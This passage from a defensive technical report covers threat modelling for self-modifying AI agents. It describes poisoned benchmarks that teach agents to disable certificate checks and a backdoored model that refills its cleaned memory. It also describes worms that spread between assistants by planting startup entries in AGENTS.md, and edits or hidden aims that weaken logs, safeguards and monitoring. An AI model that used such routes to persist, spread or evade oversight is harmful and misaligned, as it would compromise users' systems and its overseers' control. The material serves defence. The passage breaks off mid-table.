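For Thompson's compiler, $r$ is zero as long as the hidden code still recognises the compiler's source. For an agent, $r$ depends largely on selection. If the instruction lowers the score, versions without it soon replace those that have it. If it doesn't affect the score, only a chance edit will remove it. If $r$ is 5%, the instruction has a roughly even chance of lasting 14 generations.

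A harness edit is also easier to find than Thompson's backdoor, because reviewers can read its text or code. But nobody can read the agent's model. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), which studies coding agents that a model generates from a 926-word specification, compares model weights to a compiler binary that a third party updates. A compromised model could put the same flaw into every agent it writes. The paper recommends keeping the model version fixed and logging every run, which makes a compromise easier to trace but does not prevent it.

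The closest match to Thompson's attack among published experiments is the backdoored model that refilled its memory with harmful entries after Zou and colleagues had cleaned it. EvoMal's infected skills could also outlast the originals, because some agents kept copying them into new skills.

### Wheeler's double compilation

Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler $T$ to check a suspect compiler $A$. Let $s$ be the source code of $A$, and write $c(s, X)$ for the binary that compiler $X$ produces from $s$. The tester first checks that $A$ can reproduce itself, that is, $c(s, A) = A$. This is only a control, since a compiler with Thompson's backdoor would pass it.

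The tester then compiles $s$ with $T$. The result, $c(s, T)$, will usually differ from $A$ as a file, because the two compilers translate code differently. But if $s$ really is the source of $A$, the two programs should behave identically. The tester therefore uses $c(s, T)$ to compile $s$ again and checks whether

$$c(s, c(s, T)) = A,$$

bit for bit. If the files match, $A$ contains nothing that is missing from its source. The suspect compiler never runs during the two compilations, so it cannot insert anything into the result. $T$ doesn't have to be free of backdoors. It only has to lack one that reacts to $s$ in the same way, which is why an older compiler from a different developer is a good choice. Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with the widely used compiler gcc as $T$.

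The comparison requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, which language models usually don't do. Roesner and Kohno ran the altered Darwin Gödel Machine twice from the same starting point, with the same model and poisoned tasks, and it wrote a different unsafe tool each time. A mismatch between two evolved agents is therefore not evidence of tampering. Wheeler allows for inexact comparison in principle, but warns that showing that two different files behave alike is extremely difficult when an adversary may have written one of them.

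Instead, a developer could compare how two agents behave. If they behave differently on 1% of tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks will miss the difference about 5% of the time. But an attacker can choose a trigger that rarely occurs, and two agents running on the same model may share its flaws. No published work appears to have applied double-compiling to agents.

The commit stage can still be checked exactly. If the harness logs every accepted edit, a separate machine can apply the edits in order to the original files and compare the result with the running version. This would reveal a change that bypassed the log, and it complements the signed build records described earlier. As with Wheeler's test, a match shows only that the system corresponds to its records, which may themselves include harmful edits.

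Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in the source of one version and is gone from the next. The compiler built from the middle version passes the backdoor to later compilers, and a reviewer who compares only the first and last sources misses it. Similarly, a bad instruction might appear in the nightly coding assistant's prompt in version 12 and be gone in version 13, after the assistant had followed it while writing a new skill. A reviewer therefore has to see every intermediate version.

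### Evolving a contaminated agent on new tasks

If selection can put a bad instruction into an agent, it might also be able to take the instruction out. Roesner and Kohno tested this with one contaminated agent from each of their three systems, all of which had learned to switch off certificate checks. They let each agent keep evolving under four conditions:

- the original poisoned benchmark, as a control
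- the clean version of that benchmark
- CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code is both correct and secure, with an added task on certificate checking
- a purpose-built benchmark that copies the style of the poisoned tasks but penalises the flaw

The table shows how many of 30 solutions to neutral tasks were unsafe afterwards.

| System and model | Poisoned | Clean | General security | Purpose-built |
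|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 29 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because removing the flaw would not have raised the systems' scores on it. But the three runs, of ten, four and five generations, were too short to rule out a slow loss. If each generation had a 10% chance of dropping the flaw, it would still survive all three runs about 14% of the time.

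The security benchmark's failure is more worrying, because SICA's agent scored 100% on it and still wrote unsafe code for every neutral task. Roesner and Kohno trace this to the wording of the added task. Following CWEval's style, the description didn't mention security or HTTPS, and the function received the web address only when it ran. The harmful instructions and tools were usually triggered by a mention of HTTPS, so the agents passed the task about half the time without changing, and the neutral tasks triggered the flaw again.

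The purpose-built benchmark did much better, but the three systems responded differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one, which the agent still used in eight solutions. SICA rewrote its instruction so that the agent checks certificates by default and switches the check off only when a task explicitly involves self-signed certificates. Hyperagents deleted its instruction. SICA and Hyperagents both scored zero, although SICA's agent still contained a narrower form of the instruction that another task might trigger. A developer would have to read the prompts and tools as well as test the agent to tell a narrowed instruction from a deleted one.

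Each result comes from a single run. The purpose-built benchmark also required detailed knowledge of the original poison, which a company that only suspects an attack won't have.

### Spread through memories, messages and skill stores

A change can also reach agents outside the lineage in which it began. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the basic pattern as

$$W(f) \prec R(f) \prec A,$$

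where $\prec$ means "happens before". An agent writes text that an attacker has influenced to a file or memory $f$, later reads $f$ back into the model's input, and then takes a risky action, such as sending the text to another agent. Analysts usually worry most about who can write to a file, but here the damage begins when the model reads it.

Zha and Wang's program for analysing source code found 31 stores that could carry such text in three open-source agent frameworks. They don't name the frameworks because the developers are still fixing them. They report that an attack spread across different frameworks in three hops, and that models obeyed stored text more often when it arrived as a user's message than as part of the system prompt. They describe the two rates only as "high" and "lower".

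A bad change can spread more directly through a shared memory or a shared skill store such as SkillClaw's, because what one agent contributes can reach all the others. Even one agent's private memory can carry text between settings. Shah and Kathrotia cite a web agent that saved instructions from one manipulated product page and later recalled them on other sites.

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on spread between agents. Its worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, spreads between OpenClaw assistants. An infected agent persuades another to add an entry to AGENTS.md, a file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The entry makes the agent run the attacker's payload at startup and pass the entry on when it posts in a shared channel.

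The agents shared no files or memory in these tests. The worm travelled through a web page that the infected agent recommended, a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. Each payload collected information about the computer, wasted its resources or fetched orders from the attacker's server. Zhang and colleagues ran each combination of route and payload 50 times on each of four models, for 1,800 trials. The attack succeeded in 64.5% of trials, meaning that the victim stored the entry, ran the payload after a restart and passed the worm on.

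A second experiment measured how far the worm could travel along a chain of up to five agents.

| Route | Success, four models | Average chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Marketplace skill | 81% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 59% | 3.0 | 74% |

The success rates per hop are higher partly because the chain tests used MiniMax-M2.5, the most easily infected of the four models. Direct messages travelled the shortest distance because each agent reworded and weakened the text, while web pages and skills delivered an exact copy every time.

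Success ranged from 84% on MiniMax-M2.5 to 40% on Kimi K2.5. Kimi often stored the entry but refused to run the command after a restart. An agent like this can still infect others while showing no sign of harm itself. In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the entry after five restarts.

These rates come from a test network with default settings and no human bystanders, so they don't predict how fast a worm would spread in public. The victims also had no evaluation or approval stage between the message and the commit. OpenClaw's approval queue kept out all 40 payloads in Lin and colleagues' comparison, but that queue covered new skills from its learning plug-in, while ClawWorm used the agent's ordinary file-editing tool, which needs no approval by default.

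In a later version of the paper, which renames the worm AgentWorm, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's own security settings. Restricting shell commands stopped every payload, but 75% of victims still stored the entry and 70% passed it on. Running all tools in a temporary sandbox stopped the worm, because the edits to AGENTS.md disappeared with the sandbox. None of the 82 public configuration files the team could read had this setting on. The strongest written warning they tested, an instruction to agents not to change their own files at others' request, lowered the worm's success rate only from 65% to 37%.

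A self-modifying system cannot discard all its edits, so the sandbox would have to pass proposed edits to an outside approval process. Zha and Wang's defence also limits the harm from what an agent reads. It seals files that load automatically, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and reduces an agent's permissions after it reads outside material. They prove that these rules prevent persistent spread, but the proof assumes that the harness always tracks which text came from outside.

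Cleaning infected agents one at a time may not end an outbreak. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematical model, infections levelled off at 37% to 58% of agents even when half of the infected agents recovered in each cycle, because cleaned agents were reinfected. The model assumes five contacts per cycle and the success rates from the test network, so the percentages are only illustrative. An operator would do better to stop the worm from spreading first, by withdrawing the infected skill or blocking the messages, and then clean the agents.

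### Removing a change and what came from it

Suppose the coding assistant has gone through five versions:

- **Order of versions:** version 1 (trusted) → version 2 (adds skill A) → version 3 (adds skill B) → version 4 (adds skill C) → version 5 (adds skill D)
- **Origin of A and D:** the company's own tests → skill A → skill D
- **Origin of B and C:** a malicious complaint → skill B → skill C

The assistant used skill A as a template for D, and B as a template for C. If the company deletes only B, C remains. Rolling back to version 2 removes both, but also removes the harmless skill D. With complete provenance records, the company can trace C back to B, remove both, and keep A and D.

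Even a simple rollback needs provenance, because the company has to know that version 2 is the last safe one. Skill C might look safe if the assistant wrote it while working for an honest customer. Without a record that the assistant had read B before writing C, the company might choose version 4 with B deleted.

Selective removal has its own problems. If B were a line in the main prompt instead of a skill, the assistant would have read it while writing both C and D. The records would then mark both as suspect, and removing everything derived from the complaint would be the same as rolling back to version 2. Selective removal also leaves a version that nobody has tested, with A and D but not B and C, so it needs a fresh evaluation.

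| Method | What it requires | What it costs | What it may leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to a trusted version | A complete copy from before the bad input | All later improvements | State that the copy did not include |
| Remove everything derived from the bad input | Complete provenance | Good changes that drew on a bad one | Links that the records missed |
| Evolve further on corrective tasks | Knowledge of the flaw and its triggers | More evolution and testing | Unused tools and conditional instructions |
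| Restore old weights and retrain | Saved weights and training data | Computing time | Flaws in data that the bad model produced |

A rollback has to cover more than the visible files, because an agent's state also includes its session history, its memory and the inference server's cache, which stores intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, cache contents left over from abandoned steps earlier in the same session changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache corrected the decision in every affected case.

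A system can also lose provenance when it merges its memories. Another cited study tested 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging kept a claim but dropped the source's restrictions on how the agent could use it. If merging also drops the link to the source, an operator can no longer trace a bad input to the claim. Harness code therefore has to copy these links into every merged entry.

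Weight changes are harder to undo than text changes because training mixes their effects together. Let $w_0$ be the original weights and $d_i$ the data for update $i$. After $n$ updates, the weights are

$$w_n = w_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n, \qquad \Delta_i = g(w_{i-1}, d_i),$$

where $g$ is the training procedure. If $d_2$ was poisoned, subtracting $\Delta_2$ does not produce a clean model, because the training procedure calculated every later update from weights that already contained $\Delta_2$. Skill C also depended on an earlier bad change, but it is a separate file that someone can read and delete. Nobody can point to the part of $\Delta_3$ that came from $\Delta_2$.

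The company can instead restore the weights it saved before update 2 and retrain on the remaining data, but this works only if that data is clean. Lin and colleagues note that self-evolving agents often generate their own training data, so the contaminated model may have written some of the examples for updates 3 to $n$. The company would have to leave those out too, so it needs to record which version of the model produced each example. Further training against the unwanted behaviour takes less compute, but it may only make the behaviour less frequent, as further evolution did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

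None of these methods repairs harm outside the system. If the coding assistant spent three weeks writing programs that don't check certificates, restoring version 2 makes its next program safe, but the earlier ones are still running on customers' computers. The company would have to find every program that the contaminated versions wrote, tell the customers, and replace any passwords or keys that may have leaked. To find those programs, it needs a record of which version of the assistant wrote each piece of code.

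## Building a threat model for a system that proposes its own changes

Threat modelling for ordinary software starts with a diagram of the system's parts and the data that moves between them. Analysts work out what could go wrong at each point in the diagram and choose defences. The same procedure works for a self-modifying system, but an accepted proposal may add a part or a connection that the original diagram doesn't show. The analysis therefore has to cover what the system could become as well as what it is now.

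| Step | What analysts do | What self-modification alters |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | State which parts they cover and what they assume | They list the parts the system can edit separately from the fixed ones |
| Data flows | Draw how data moves between the parts | An edit can add a flow |
| Trust boundaries | Mark the points where the degree of trust changes | An outsider's text can later become a trusted instruction |
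| Assets | List what needs protection | Tests, logs and approvals matter more, because they govern later changes |
| Adversaries | List them by the access they have | Slight access can have lasting effects, and the system itself may cause harm |
| Threats | Go through every part and flow | They follow each threat into later versions |
| Ranking | Compare likelihood and harm | Harm depends on how long a change lasts and how many users it reaches |
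| Controls | Assign a defence to each threat | The system may be able to edit the defence |
| Remaining risk | Record what the defences leave | The record holds only for versions that still meet its assumptions |

### Scope and data flows

Shah and Kathrotia's framework for self-improving harnesses identifies three design choices that a scope statement should settle: who proposes changes, what the proposer may edit, and where the evaluator runs. In the nightly coding assistant, the model that helps customers by day also writes the proposals, and it may edit the prompt, the skills and the harness code. Suppose the scoring program runs on a separate machine, but the code that logs the assistant's commands is part of the harness. Writing this down exposes a weakness, because the assistant can edit a source of evidence about its own behaviour.

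The company also records what it leaves out of the threat model. For example, it can't inspect how the supplier trained the model, so it might write down the assumption that the model has no backdoor.

Shah and Kathrotia's work on auditing agents contains a good example of such a statement. Their adversary controls the content an agent reads, and through it what the agent writes to memory, but cannot modify the harness or the audit records. They exclude a compromised harness, a compromised inference server and an operator who can rewrite the records. They also name two gaps in their design: actions through channels the harness doesn't log, and floods of events that overwhelm the harness.

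The coding assistant's company can't copy this statement unchanged. A customer's complaint may lead to a patch to the harness, so an adversary can modify the harness indirectly by filing one. The company can safely rule this out only for files that the assistant can't edit.

Analysts need an inventory of parts to draw the data flows. Gertler and colleagues divide a harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, stored instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification and logging, and the runtime that handles retries and timeouts. For each component, the analysts note which programs and people can write to it and which parts read it.

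An ordinary diagram would show the assistant's current connections. Suppose a new skill speeds up builds by saving files in a shared folder, which the nightly job later reads. The skill has created a route from customers' repositories to the job that commits changes, and the diagram doesn't show it.

Analysts can't examine every version the assistant might turn into. They can look for properties that no automatic change is able to remove. Let $v_0$ be the current version, and write $v \to v'$ if the system can change $v$ into $v'$ without a person's approval. A property $I$ holds for every version the system can reach in this way if

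$$I(v_0) \quad \text{and} \quad \big(I(v) \text{ and } v \to v'\big) \Rightarrow I(v').$$

A property holds for every version that automatic changes can produce if the current version has it and no automatic change can remove it. One candidate is "the assistant can contact only the addresses on this list", enforced by a firewall that the assistant cannot configure. Analysts can then rule out direct leaks to other addresses for all these versions at once. "The assistant asks before it installs software" doesn't qualify if the rule is a line in an editable prompt. The diagram should distinguish the two kinds of property, perhaps with solid lines for limits that outside software enforces and dashed lines for connections that an edit could add or remove.

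### Trust boundaries and assets

The coding assistant's data crosses seven boundaries on its way from an outsider to a new version:

| Boundary | What crosses it | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Complaints, repositories, packages and web pages | Outsiders' text enters the company's records |
| Diagnosis | Records that the nightly job selects | The text becomes evidence about a fault |
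| Proposal | The model's written diagnosis | An explanation becomes a prompt line, skill or patch |
| Evaluation | A changed copy of the assistant | A test machine runs code that nobody has approved |
| Approval | The proposal and its scores | The proposal gains permission to take effect |
| Commit | The accepted files | One change reaches every customer |
| Service | The new version's work | Its transcripts become the next night's records |

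The self-modification boundary lies between the proposal and the commit. Many threats begin earlier, because text can become more trusted each time it crosses a boundary, without anyone deciding that it should.

Analysts can find boundaries inside these stages by identifying where the harness moves information. Shah and Kathrotia list eight kinds of transfer: reading the environment, assembling the model's input, condensing it, writing memories, merging them, acting, rolling back, and delegating to another agent. A transfer can admit unchecked content, lose something when it rewrites content, or restore an earlier state incompletely. Rewriting can lose information without an attacker; in one test suite that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that condensed an agent's input kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average. If the nightly job condenses 40 transcripts before diagnosis, a customer's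 instruction never to alter a production setting could disappear, and the diagnosis might then treat the assistant's refusal to alter it as a fault.

The assets include customers' code and data, along with the assistant's prompt, skills, tests and logs. The company should also list the key that signs approvals, the last version it trusts, and its engineers' reviewing time. An attacker who wastes that time can weaken the approval process without changing any software.

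### Adversaries and the access they need

Lin and colleagues sort adversaries into five tiers by the channel they control. An adversary can belong to more than one.

| Tier | Channel | Example for the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | User interface | A customer who submits tasks and complaints |
| T2 | External data | Someone who publishes a page or repository that it reads |
| T3 | Evaluation signal | Someone who writes its standard tasks or can influence the scores |
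| T4 | Supply chain | Someone who alters a model or software package before the company installs it |
| T5 | Peer agent | Another agent that sends it messages or skills, if the company allows this |

The tiers have no place for an employee who can approve a patch or edit the standard tasks, so the company should add one.

Lin and colleagues claim that self-evolution narrows the gap between the tiers. To have a lasting effect on a fixed agent, an attacker normally has to tamper with the software before delivery. In a self-evolving agent, they argue, a T1 adversary who gets a single poisoned input through the loop can corrupt the stored state in a way that once required T4 access. The attacks that used only submitted tasks to plant hidden rules in skills support the part of this claim about persistence.

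The two kinds of access still aren't equivalent. Someone who tampers with a software package can insert harmful code directly, but a customer has to get a complaint selected, diagnosed the way they intended, turned into a harmful proposal and accepted. If each of these four steps succeeds half the time, one attempt succeeds about 6% of the time. But the customer can try again every night. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 nights is about 86%.

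How far a customer's influence reaches also depends on the product. Hermes, the assistant that writes skills without asking, runs on a user's own machine, so a bad skill may affect only that user. The coding assistant uses one skill library for all customers, so a bad skill there is much closer to a supply-chain attack.

### Finding threats with STRIDE

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers introduced in 1999, is named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Analysts consider each kind for every part and flow in the diagram.

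| Category | Meaning | Example in the self-modification loop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or program | A complaint contains a forged line that claims to come from the harness |
| Tampering | Altering data or code without permission | Someone replaces a patch after an engineer approves it |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no reliable record can prove it | Missing logs hide who supplied the evidence for a change |
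| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone who shouldn't have it | A skill built from one customer's session contains that customer's access key |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unavailable | Proposals multiply until they use up the testing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | A harness edit lets a tool run without consent |

Self-modification can turn an ordinary request into denial of service. One of Lin and colleagues' payloads asked Hermes for a skill that would review all the other skills and save improved versions. Each new skill could set off another review and produce more skills, and Hermes had no limit on their number. OpenClaw's reward threshold for storing experience slows this kind of growth.

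STRIDE doesn't cover every harm well. In another example from Lin and colleagues, a user tells Hermes in confidence about stress at work, and its background review writes a skill that searches later messages for signs of the user's emotional state. The assistant has begun to build a profile that the user never asked for, even though no stranger has obtained the data. Lin and colleagues therefore add privacy to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security analysts traditionally protect.

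The certificate flaw that Roesner and Kohno produced with poisoned benchmarks is also hard to classify, because nobody forged an identity or altered a protected file, and the systems made only changes their designers permitted. Analysts who look only for unauthorised actions would miss it. Analysts should go through STRIDE once for the current system and again for each kind of change the system may make. For every flow, they should ask whether its contents could lead the system to weaken itself through permitted steps.

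### OWASP, MAESTRO and ATLAS

Published frameworks list threats that a team might not think of. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) released its current list of risks for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts contributed. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. OWASP links these risks to real incidents such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

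The list also introduces "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as the principle that an agent should have only the autonomy its task requires. For the coding assistant, this would mean asking whether it needs to edit its harness. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* recommends using the list for threat modelling before deployment and tracing how one risk leads to another.

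None of the ten categories is specifically about self-modification. The category for poisoned memory covers one way an attack can persist, and the one for rogue agents covers systems that depart from their intended behaviour. When Lin and colleagues matched the categories to self-evolving agents, they added two threats: improvement loops that consume unlimited resources, and user profiles that become more detailed as each version inherits the previous version's memories.

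The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published MAESTRO, a method for modelling threats to agentic AI, in 2025. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. Analysts examine each layer and then look for attacks that cross between them. MAESTRO is more useful than a list of risks for tracing the certificate flaw, which could start in the data, pass through evaluation and end in the agent framework. Threats to the evaluation layer include manipulated metrics and poisoned monitoring data, which both matter for a self-modification loop. But the loop has no layer of its own, so analysts have to add the order of events and the possibility that one layer rewrites another.

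MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in the September 2025 release (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 in version 5.1.0 by November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). Vectra AI also mentions version 5.4.0, from February 2026, and in May Cunningham (2026), writing for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, announced more techniques, mitigations and case studies. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that teams assess ATLAS as a shared vocabulary for security risks, which they may otherwise overlook or reduce to a checkbox exercise.

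ATLAS gives each technique a maturity label that shows how much evidence there is for the threat. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown the technique working in a research or academic setting. Higher labels cover demonstrations on realistic systems and use by actual attackers. By this standard, a poisoned benchmark attack on a self-modifying agent is feasible, since the published evidence comes from research systems. ATLAS also includes techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and altering its configuration, which are individual steps in an attack on the loop. It catalogues what adversaries do, so it is not meant to cover harmful edits that the system proposes without an attacker.

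In a study of OpenClaw, MITRE CTID (2026) also mapped attack patterns to ATLAS techniques to find chokepoints, the steps on which many attacks depend. The coding assistant's commit stage is an obvious chokepoint, because every lasting change to its prompt, skills or harness should pass through it.

A company can start with these general frameworks and extend them to its own system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends this layered approach and asks for specialists in both machine learning and cybersecurity. It warns that without both kinds of specialist, a threat model may be too abstract to act on or too narrow to anticipate how threats will develop.

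### Lin and colleagues' matrix

Lin and colleagues built a matrix for self-evolving agents. Its rows are five modules that can change: Brain (the model's weights), Cognitive Resource (prompts and memory), Execution (tools and skills), Self-Design (the agent's workflow, limits and procedure for changing itself) and Collective (the agent's relations with other agents). Its columns are five stages: Bootstrap (the initial set-up), Propose, Evaluate, Commit and Serve (ordinary use). Each of the 25 cells describes what an attacker could reach in one module at one stage, and the table gives an example threat for each.

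| | Bootstrap | Propose | Evaluate | Commit | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain** | Backdoored base model | Poisoned training data | Exploitable scores | Safety lost when models merge | Jailbreaks |
| **Cognitive Resource** | Poisoned starting memory | False memories | Manipulated search ranking | Inherited false memories | Poisoned documents |
| **Execution** | Excessive permissions | Unsafe new tools | Slow safety tools dropped | Dangerous combinations of tools | Instructions in tool output |
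| **Self-Design** | Missing or editable limits | Rewritten guardrails | Manipulated test environment | Safeguards that weaken with each version | New design that avoids monitoring |
| **Collective** | Compromised first agent | Malicious shared knowledge | Competition that favours unsafe agents | Self-copying agents | Collusion |

The matrix is a good way to find gaps. The coding assistant's company can skip most of the Brain row, because the weights never change, and the Collective row as long as the assistant exchanges nothing with other agents. But the matrix needs two more columns, one for diagnosis and one for approval. Lin and colleagues include diagnosis in the Propose stage, and their definition of self-evolution leaves no place for an approval stage. An analyst who used only their five columns could overlook false evidence in a complaint and the pressure on a tired engineer.

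The paper rates 17 of the 25 cells as critical (which it defines as having no effective defence), seven as high and one as partly mitigated. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, based on a theoretical analysis of each cell. They cover what self-evolution exposes and whether defences exist, not how often attacks are likely to succeed. The paper's heat map uses a different scale with five levels, and marks the whole Self-Design row as "catastrophic", a level that the paper's summary of the ratings leaves out.

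The experiments on OpenClaw and Hermes cannot confirm the ratings. Lin and colleagues report that their 40 scenarios span 20 cells, but the scenarios' labels cover only 18. Four of the seven uncovered cells are in the Bootstrap column. The tests changed memory and skills but did not retrain the underlying model, so the scenarios labelled Brain provide little evidence about the danger of changing weights.

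One result also counts against the claim that critical cells have no effective defence. Seven payloads had labels from the Self-Design row, and OpenClaw's approval queue held all seven. No user had to judge them in the test, but the queue is still a defence, if an imperfect one. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend keeping critical safety limits outside the process that the agent can optimise. The severe ratings suit a system that can edit its entire change procedure better than one with a fixed core. An analyst should therefore use the matrix to find threats, then rate them for the system at hand.

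### Ranking threats by reach and duration

Analysts usually rank a threat by its likelihood and the harm it would do. For a self-modifying system, a simple way to compare two threats of similar severity is to estimate

$$\text{exposure} = p \times N \times D,$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $N$ the number of customers affected and $D$ the number of days before someone removes the harm. Suppose an injected instruction works half the time but affects one customer for one day. Its exposure is 0.5 customer-days. A false complaint that changes the assistant only 1% of the time, but affects 2,000 customers for three weeks, has an exposure of 420 customer-days. If the company ranked the two by success rate alone, it would work on the wrong one first.

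Risk also depends on which part of the system changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), an untested design proposal, rates the risk of a change to stored memory as low to moderate, to skills as moderate, to prompts and planning as moderate to high, and to weights as high. A change to the process that produces later improvements gets the highest rating. This order is a sensible starting point, and it casts doubt on the coding assistant's rule that prompt changes take effect automatically. But the effect of an edit should be able to override its category. For example, editing a prompt line about code formatting is safer than editing a skill that handles passwords, even though prompts have the higher risk rating.

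### Controls and remaining risk for the coding assistant

For each control, a threat model should identify the program or person that enforces it and whether the assistant can change it. Teams often skip this. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, between 84% and 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness.

The table applies the procedure to eight threats. The controls it lists are ones the company could add, since the assistant's current rule checks only whether the scores fall.

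| Entry point | Access needed | Stage affected | Consequence | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False complaint | Customer account (T1) | Diagnose | A new prompt line weakens a security setting for everyone | Repeat the failure on the company's own repository, and have an engineer decide on security settings | The engineer may accept a convincing but false cause |
| Instructions hidden in a repository or package | Ability to publish code (T2) | Record and diagnose | An outsider's command becomes a stored instruction | Source labels, and no shell or passwords for the diagnosing model | False facts may work where commands fail |
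| Many tasks that teach a hidden rule | Customer accounts (T1) | Propose and commit | A skill contains a backdoor | Limit each customer's share of the records, and quarantine new skills | An attacker may use many accounts and a trigger that no test includes |
| Poisoned standard tasks | Control of a task source (T3) | Evaluate | An unsafe change raises the score | Security tasks that the company writes itself | The tasks may not cover the flaw |
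| Altered software package | Control of a supplier (T4) | Propose and commit | A new skill leaks customers' data | Fixed package versions, and no network access for new skills | The company may approve a package that is already harmful |
| Code in a proposal under test | Influence over a proposal (T1 or T2) | Evaluate | The code steals passwords before anyone approves it | A disposable sandbox with no real passwords or shared cache | The sandbox may have a flaw |
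| Edit to a log, test or permission | No attacker needed | Propose and approve | Later checks miss harmful changes | Read-only storage, and a person's consent for new permissions | Existing permissions may combine in harmful ways |
| Flood of plausible proposals | Many complaints, or a fault in the loop | Approve | Engineers approve changes without reading them | A nightly limit, with unread proposals kept out of use | Useful repairs have to wait |

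Some controls cover several rows, so the company can start with those. A sandbox without real passwords limits the damage from a hostile package, a hidden instruction or a mistaken patch. Other controls create new problems. For example, a cap on each customer's share of the records could hide a genuine fault that affects only the largest customer.

The entry for remaining risk should be specific enough for someone to accept or reject. "Human error" is too vague. A useful entry would record that one engineer may approve a harmful change to a download setting, that the head of engineering accepts this risk, and that the acceptance lapses if the job submits more than six proposals a night. Lapse conditions are especially important here because the system's own growth may invalidate an assumption that was true when someone accepted the risk.

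### One hostile bug report

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to switch off certificate checking for everyone. The attacker opens a customer account, reports that downloads fail whenever checking is on, and supplies a repository that does fail this way because its code detects the check.

Under the company's current rules, this could work without any further access. If the nightly job selects the complaint and the model accepts its explanation, the assistant may propose a prompt line that turns the check off, and the line would take effect overnight because it doesn't lower the scores. With the added controls, the report would meet these obstacles:

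1. **Intake.** The harness labels the complaint and repository as outsiders' material and counts repeated reports from one account as one. This may keep a lone complaint out of the night's most common failures. An attacker with 20 accounts would probably get past it.
2. **Diagnosis.** The job repeats the download from a repository that the company wrote. It succeeds with the check on, so the job rejects the proposed cause. This is the earliest point at which a control should stop the attack outright.
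3. **Proposal.** Suppose the diagnosis gets through and the model writes the prompt line. A sorting program outside the assistant recognises a change to certificate checking and sends it to an engineer. It could miss a vaguer line that tells the assistant to use "the compatible download method".
4. **Evaluation.** The changed copy writes programs for ordinary websites, and a scanner finds that they don't check certificates. The proposal fails even though its task scores are good. This control catches the vague wording too, provided that the tasks lead the copy to use the new method.
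5. **Approval.** If the scanner misses the flaw, the harness still applies a rule that no security setting may change on outsiders' evidence alone. For this rule to apply, the source label has to survive the earlier stages, and the program or engineer has to recognise that the change affects security.
6. **Commit.** A separate program confirms that the files match the approved ones. It stops an attacker from swapping the patch at the last minute, but if the engineer has approved the harmful line, it will correctly install it.
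7. **Service.** The company first gives the new version to a small group of customers and scans the code it writes for them. By this stage the attack has succeeded, so the control limits the number of victims. A record of which version wrote each program lets the company find and repair the affected ones.

Only the controls at diagnosis, evaluation and approval are likely to stop the report completely. Diagnosis tests whether the claim is true, evaluation tests what the changed assistant does, and approval depends on whether the evidence is good enough for such a change. Because these checks differ, an attacker who can defeat one cannot necessarily defeat the others.

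### Harmful proposals without an attacker

A self-modifying system can produce the same dangerous proposal without hostile input. Of the 58 entries in Lin and colleagues' catalogue of threats, 12 need no outside adversary. These include unsafe tools that an agent creates by mistake, permissions that grow in small steps, and safety filters that disappear because they slow the agent down. Aikido's summary likewise describes OWASP's category for rogue agents as covering both misaligned and compromised agents.

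Suppose the coding assistant proposes removing a slow logging step. An attacker might have prompted the proposal with complaints about delays. The model might have misread a timeout, or a search for higher scores might have favoured speed. The model might also have learned in training to pursue an aim that its developers didn't intend and that less logging would serve. The patch could be identical in all four cases, and it would do the same damage to later investigations. The threat model should therefore list the harmful change once, with all its possible causes, and include at least one control that works whatever the cause.

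Experiments have shown attackers, diagnostic errors and selection for scores all producing harmful changes, but the evidence for unintended aims in a self-modification loop is less direct. Lin and colleagues argue that evaluation will favour versions that look safe in tests and behave unsafely in use, because real safety measures reduce performance. They cite research in which hidden behaviour survived safety training, and other research in which a model that learned to exploit its rewards later misbehaved in other ways. Both concerned models that people trained rather than agents that changed themselves, and the tests on OpenClaw and Hermes didn't look for deception. A developer can still prepare for unintended aims with little extra work, since many of the necessary controls also protect against attackers and mistakes.

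| Control | Attacker | Honest error | System's own aims |
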